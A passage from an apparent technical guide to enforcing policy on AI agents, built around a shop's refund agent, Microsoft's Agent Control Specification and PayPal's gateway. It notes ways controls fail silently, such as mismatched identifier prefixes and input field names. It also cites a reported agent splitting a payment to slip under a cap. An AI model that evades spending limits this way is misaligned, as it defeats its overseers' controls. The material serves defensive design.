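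This design leaves out some evidence. If a customer record left the company inside a prompt, the usage record would show that an agent had contacted an outside model, but not what it sent. PayPal's data-protection filter logs an event when it finds sensitive data, but it misses data it doesn't recognize. Errico's receipts, by contrast, include the session's context, which can contain the customer's words. He also lists logs as one way sensitive data can leak, and suggests filtering what goes into them.

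The shop can treat different kinds of traffic differently. For refunds, it could keep the order number, amount, rule and approval for as long as it needs them for its accounts, since they contain little personal detail. It could store the conversation separately, let only investigators read it, and delete it after a few weeks unless someone disputes the refund.

A hash chain complicates deletion, because removing text from an entry changes the entry's fingerprint. The shop can avoid this by storing the conversation's text elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the chained log. An investigator can then check the text against the fingerprint until the shop deletes the text, which leaves the chain intact. The shop should add a long random value to each conversation before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message,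 such as a name and an order number, and confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint.

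## One policy across many frameworks and agents

The $500 rule is easy to apply while the shop has only one kind of agent. Suppose the refund agent is written in Python with LangChain, and another team builds a warranty agent in TypeScript that can also issue refunds. The rule should work the same way in both. If the shop checks refunds in a library, it has to connect that library to each framework in each language. A gateway works with any framework, but it needs a translator for each message format and covers only the agents whose traffic passes through it.

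### An adapter for every framework

An adapter is the code that connects a library to a framework, and each framework has its own place to attach one. Microsoft connects its toolkit through callback handlers in LangChain, task decorators in CrewAI, plugins in Google's Agent Development Kit and middleware in its own Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* covers more than ten frameworks. Every adapter extends the same base class, so the rest of the toolkit can treat them alike. A company whose framework isn't covered has to write its own adapter.

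Adapters also need maintenance, because the framework and the toolkit keep changing. Microsoft's *Releases* lists ten versions of the toolkit between April 22 and June 9, 2026. One fixed a TypeScript package that Microsoft had published without its encryption module. Another made a breaking change by merging 45 Python packages into five, although the old names still redirect to the new packages. A company that checks actions in a library has to apply updates like these to every agent application.

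A kernel-level control needs no adapters, since programs in every language use the same system calls, but it can't read the refund amount.

### One toolkit, two identifier formats

When versions of a product for different programming languages diverge, the same rule can give different results. Microsoft documents a case in its toolkit, which gives each agent a decentralized identifier, a text label tied to a cryptographic key. The identifier begins with `did:mesh:` in Python and .NET, but with `did:agentmesh:` in TypeScript, Rust and Go. Keys and signatures work the same way with either prefix, but a rule for agents that match `did:mesh:*` doesn't apply to those whose identifiers begin with `did:agentmesh:`.

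The consequences depend on how the shop writes the rule. If it permits refunds for `did:mesh:*` and denies everything else, the warranty agent can't issue refunds, and its developers will notice at once. If it forbids refunds over $500 for `did:mesh:*` and permits other refunds, the warranty agent can issue a $620 refund without triggering an error.

Microsoft suggests matching `did:*`, converting identifiers to one format before they reach the policy engine, or generating them all with the same family of software development kits (SDKs). Matching `did:*` is the easiest option, but it selects every agent, so the shop couldn't use it to select only the agents that issue refunds.

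The formats also differ after the prefix. A sample policy in Microsoft's TypeScript tutorial applies to `did:agentmesh:analytics-*`, which depends on a readable name. The Python identifiers have only hexadecimal digits after the prefix, so changing the prefix wouldn't make them match.

Microsoft planned to adopt `did:agentmesh` everywhere in version 4.0, but the release notes for versions 4.0 (June 1) and 4.1 (June 9) don't mention the change. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), dated May 17, requires `did:mesh` in all five languages and leaves the switch to "a future version", although a Microsoft code change in April had already moved .NET to `did:agentmesh`. The list of known limitations still showed .NET with the old prefix in May. A company that mixes languages should create an agent with each SDK and test its rules on every agent.

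### The Agent Control Specification

In June 2026, Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which is meant to let a company write a policy once and use it with any framework. Its central part is a manifest, a file that declares which policies apply and when to evaluate them. It can also list the agent's tools with their security labels, name classifiers that supply evidence, and configure a system for human approval.

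The harness and its adapter, which ACS calls the host, can request a decision at eight points in an agent's run. The last column gives examples of how the shop could use them:

| Point | When the host calls ACS | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | Check the agent's configuration |
| `input` | When a message arrives | Look for prompt injection |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives a prompt | Keep out other customers' records |
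| `post_model_call` | After the model replies | Inspect the reply before acting on it |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Apply the $500 rule |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns a result | Remove card numbers |
| `output` | Before the final answer goes out | Check the message to the customer |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Record a summary |

A manifest for the refund rule, adapted from Microsoft's email example, might look like this:

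```
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
metadata:
  name: refund-agent
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
    policy:
      id: refund_policy
policies:
  refund_policy:
    type: rego
    bundle: ./policy
    query: data.refund_agent.verdict
tools:
  issue_refund:
    type: Tool
    id: issue_refund
    clearance: internal
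```

When the model requests the $620 refund, the host gives ACS a snapshot, a structured description of the call and its context. ACS picks out the arguments, gathers any evidence the manifest requires, and evaluates the Rego policy. It then returns a verdict, which the host has to carry out. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform. "Transform" replaces the content, for example with a redacted version.

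The shop's policy could allow refunds up to $500 and return "escalate" for larger ones. The host would then send the $620 refund to an employee, or refuse it if the shop has no approval system. The shop would not need a separate tool for large refunds, as it would have under the toolkit's approval example.

### What moves between frameworks

The manifest and its policies are portable because the ACS SDKs for Python, Node.js, .NET and Rust all use the same core program. In Microsoft's example, a Python host and a Node.js host load one manifest and both refuse an email to an outside recipient. Automated tests check that .NET and Rust also return the same verdicts. The shared core removes one cause of drift, because the languages no longer have separate policy engines.

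The adapters are not portable, and each one builds its own snapshot. ACS guarantees the same verdict only for the same manifest, snapshot and evidence. If the policy sets the limit at 50,000 cents, an adapter that supplies a 620-dollar refund as "620" will get it approved. The two identifier formats could also lead to a wrong verdict, since ACS would evaluate whichever one the host put in the snapshot.

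A company can also share only a policy language, such as Rego or Cedar. Microsoft points out that these languages have no concept of an agent's run, so each team has to decide when to consult the engine, what to send it and how to enforce the answer:

| What the agents share | Rego or Cedar alone | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Yes | Yes |
| When to check | No | Yes |
| The layout of the input | No | Partly, because each host supplies the context |
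| The possible verdicts | No | Yes |
| The code that intercepts a call and enforces the verdict | No | No |

Differences in how teams structure the input can disable a shared prohibition. Suppose one team sends the refund amount as `input.amount` and another as `input.args.amount`. In Rego, a condition on a missing field is not satisfied. A rule that allows refunds when `input.amount <= 500` would refuse all of the second team's refunds, which someone would soon notice. But a rule that denies refunds when `input.amount > 500` would never apply to them. As with the identifiers, a prohibition that fails to match lets the forbidden action through, so shared rules are safer written as permissions, with refusal as the default.

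### Who has adopted ACS

In June 2026, ACS was in public preview, and Microsoft warned that its details might change. The toolkit's version already differed from the original. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the toolkit used the "transform" verdict instead of the original's method of redacting content, and added built-in support for Cedar and the approval settings. A manifest that relies on these features may not work with the original.

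Microsoft quotes eleven partners in support of ACS, but CrewAI is the only one that makes a widely used agent framework. Most of the others are consultancies or sell monitoring or security products. In its statement, CrewAI endorses the idea of a portable standard but doesn't say it has built ACS into its framework. Microsoft supplies adapters itself, including one for its own Agent Framework. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) described the toolkit's next version as the test of how well ACS works across frameworks.

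A rival standard, the Agent Control Standard, has the same initials. A separate working group published it on May 27, and Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* describes it. A company that sees "ACS support" in a product's description should check which standard the vendor means.

### Translators at a gateway

The work of applying a policy at a gateway depends on the message formats agents use rather than their frameworks. Tool traffic is fairly simple to handle if the tools use MCP, which Microsoft describes as a consistent interface. Tools that don't use MCP still need their own translators.

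Model traffic is harder, because vendors use different formats. If PayPal's gateway converted each format directly into every other, N formats would need

N × (N − 1)

converters. Five formats would need 20, and a sixth would add ten more. Sasidharan and colleagues instead translate every format into a common intermediate one, and from there into the format the vendor expects. Each format then needs only one codec, a piece of code that translates in both directions. PayPal has five general-purpose codecs, and a sixth format would need only one more.

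Translation can lose information that the common format has no place for, so PayPal's gateway usually passes a message through unchanged if the application and the vendor use the same format. If only the outer structure differs, the gateway rewrites that structure and keeps the content.

When Google's Gemini models request a tool, they attach a signature that the agent has to return on the next turn. Some agents drop this unfamiliar field, which would stop them from using tools over several turns. PayPal's gateway hides the signature inside the tool call's identifier, which agents do return, and restores it before the next request reaches Google. Because the gateway handles this, application teams don't each have to fix it.

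Vendors keep changing their formats, so gateways can become outdated too. PayPal's gateway counts request fields that its codecs don't recognize, and a test stops the build if developers haven't decided how to treat a known field. PayPal also keeps one shared file of the names that its Go and Rust programs exchange, and tests both programs against it. A similar test might have caught the mismatch in Microsoft's identifiers.

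### How PayPal moved its applications

PayPal had hundreds of applications in production and did not want every team to have to update its integration. It put Envoy, its new proxy, in front of the existing gateway, so at first nothing behind it changed. It then moved authentication, credentials, translation, spending controls and policy into the new system one at a time. The applications kept using the same entry point while PayPal measured how much traffic the new system handled. PayPal is still retiring the old gateway.

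PayPal took similar care when it replaced its policy engine with Open Policy Agent. It ran both engines side by side and tested that they made identical decisions. Sasidharan and colleagues report no regressions during the monitored rollout.

This approach worked because the applications already sent their traffic to a PayPal gateway. If the shop's two agents contact model vendors and tool servers directly, their teams have to change at least the address and credential. That's still less work than adding a hook to every agent, and it doesn't depend on the framework. But the gateway won't cover an agent that nobody redirects.

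### A limit that 20 agents share

Even identical rules don't enforce a shared limit if each agent keeps its own count. If the shop runs 20 copies of the refund agent and each one stops at $10,000, they can together pay out

20 × $10,000 = $200,000

The simplest remedy is to give each copy a fixed share of $500 a day. This adds no delay and needs no shared service, but it wastes much of the limit. If every refund is $300, each copy can issue only one, and the total stops at $6,000. No copy can issue a $620 refund, even after an employee approves it. The shop also has to recalculate the shares whenever it adds copies, and a copy that restarts has to recover its count.

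Alternatively, the library in each copy can consult a central counter before it issues a refund. This takes a network trip, and the counter has to check the total and add the new amount in a single step. Otherwise, all 20 copies could read a total of $9,500 at the same moment and each issue a $480 refund, bringing the total to $19,100. Each library should reserve the amount first and release it if the payment fails. If no reply arrives, the reservation should stay until the refund server confirms whether the payment went through.

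ACS doesn't solve this problem. It is stateless, like the toolkit's earlier engine, so two hosts can supply it with the same outdated total. In May, Microsoft added limits to the toolkit that cover the combined activity of all agents in a workflow, but the shop would have to check whether 20 copies serving separate customers count as one workflow.

A gateway can keep the counter instead. PolicyLayer, which promotes rule-based controls for MCP, gives an example with limits of $500 for a single charge and $10,000 a day, almost the same as the shop's. An agent can't skip the gateway's counter if the refund server accepts calls only from the gateway.

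| Method | Added delay | If it fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Almost none | One copy loses its count | Wastes part of the limit |
| Central counter used by libraries | A network trip for each refund | All copies must stop or risk exceeding the limit | A faulty or compromised agent can skip it |
| Counter at the gateway | A trip to a shared store, if the gateway runs as several copies | All refunds through the gateway must stop, or risk exceeding the limit | Misses refunds that take another route |

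### What to count

A daily total won't catch every way around the rules. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent that splits a $5,000 payment into five transfers to stay under a $1,000 cap. At the shop, two copies of the agent could each refund $310 for the same espresso machine without needing approval. In another of Forrester's examples, five agents each obey a limit of one contact a day but together send the same customer five messages.

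Both problems come from counting per transaction or per agent. The shop could apply the $500 rule to the total refunded for each order and limit messages per customer. Forrester describes vendors that similarly tie payments to an invoice number.

Detailed records make such limits easier to add. PayPal records each user's spending by model and period. Let c(u, m, w) be the amount that user u has spent on model m in period w. A budget of θ for a set of models S is used up when

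Σ c(u, m, w) ≥ θ, summed over every model m in S

A new budget therefore applies to spending that PayPal has already recorded in the current period. If the shop recorded refunds by product in the same way, a limit on espresso machine refunds introduced at noon would include that morning's refunds. The limit could block further refunds immediately, so the shop should test it against the current totals first. PayPal uses one time zone for all regions, so every copy of the gateway starts a new day at the same moment.

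### How long an old rule stays in force

If the shop lowers its approval limit to $200, each enforcement point applies the old limit until the change reaches it. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a proposal for distributing policies, reports that companies now copy policies beyond the toolkit's templates into a project folder, build them into container images, or devise their own method for each deployment. An agent that reads its policy only at startup keeps the old limit until it restarts. If the shop replaces its 20 copies one at a time and each takes three minutes, both limits are in use for about an hour. The warranty agent could take days longer if its team releases updates once a week.

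PayPal combines its policies, access data and organization chart into a numbered bundle. Each copy of the gateway regularly asks whether a newer bundle exists and loads it without restarting. If every step succeeds, the old rule lasts no longer than

time to build the bundle + time between checks + time to load it

Sasidharan and colleagues don't give these times. If the check ran every 30 seconds and the other steps took a few seconds, the change would reach every copy in under a minute.

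Libraries can fetch policies in the same way, so in-process checks don't have to be slow to update. But the shop would have to set this up in every agent, and an agent that lost its connection could keep the old limit indefinitely. Giving each policy an expiry time would prevent that, but refunds would stop if the policy expired while the distribution service was down. ACS manifests can inherit rules from a file at a web address, but the toolkit combines the files before it evaluates anything, so a change at that address has no effect until the toolkit combines them again.

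Teams can have different limits even when policy is distributed centrally. At PayPal, a central team can lock certain limits, and business units set their own within them. The central team usually has to approve a unit's new spending cap before it takes effect, and nobody can approve their own request. PayPal can also tie an approval to the exact changes the reviewer saw, so a later edit doesn't take effect unnoticed. The shop could lock a $500 cap on unapproved refunds and let the warranty team choose a lower one.

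PayPal's rules can also select models by tag, so existing rules cover any new model that has the right tag. If the shop tagged its refund tools "refund", the same rule would apply to `issue_refund` and to any refund tool the warranty team added later. The shop would also need to refuse calls to untagged tools, in case a developer forgot the tag.
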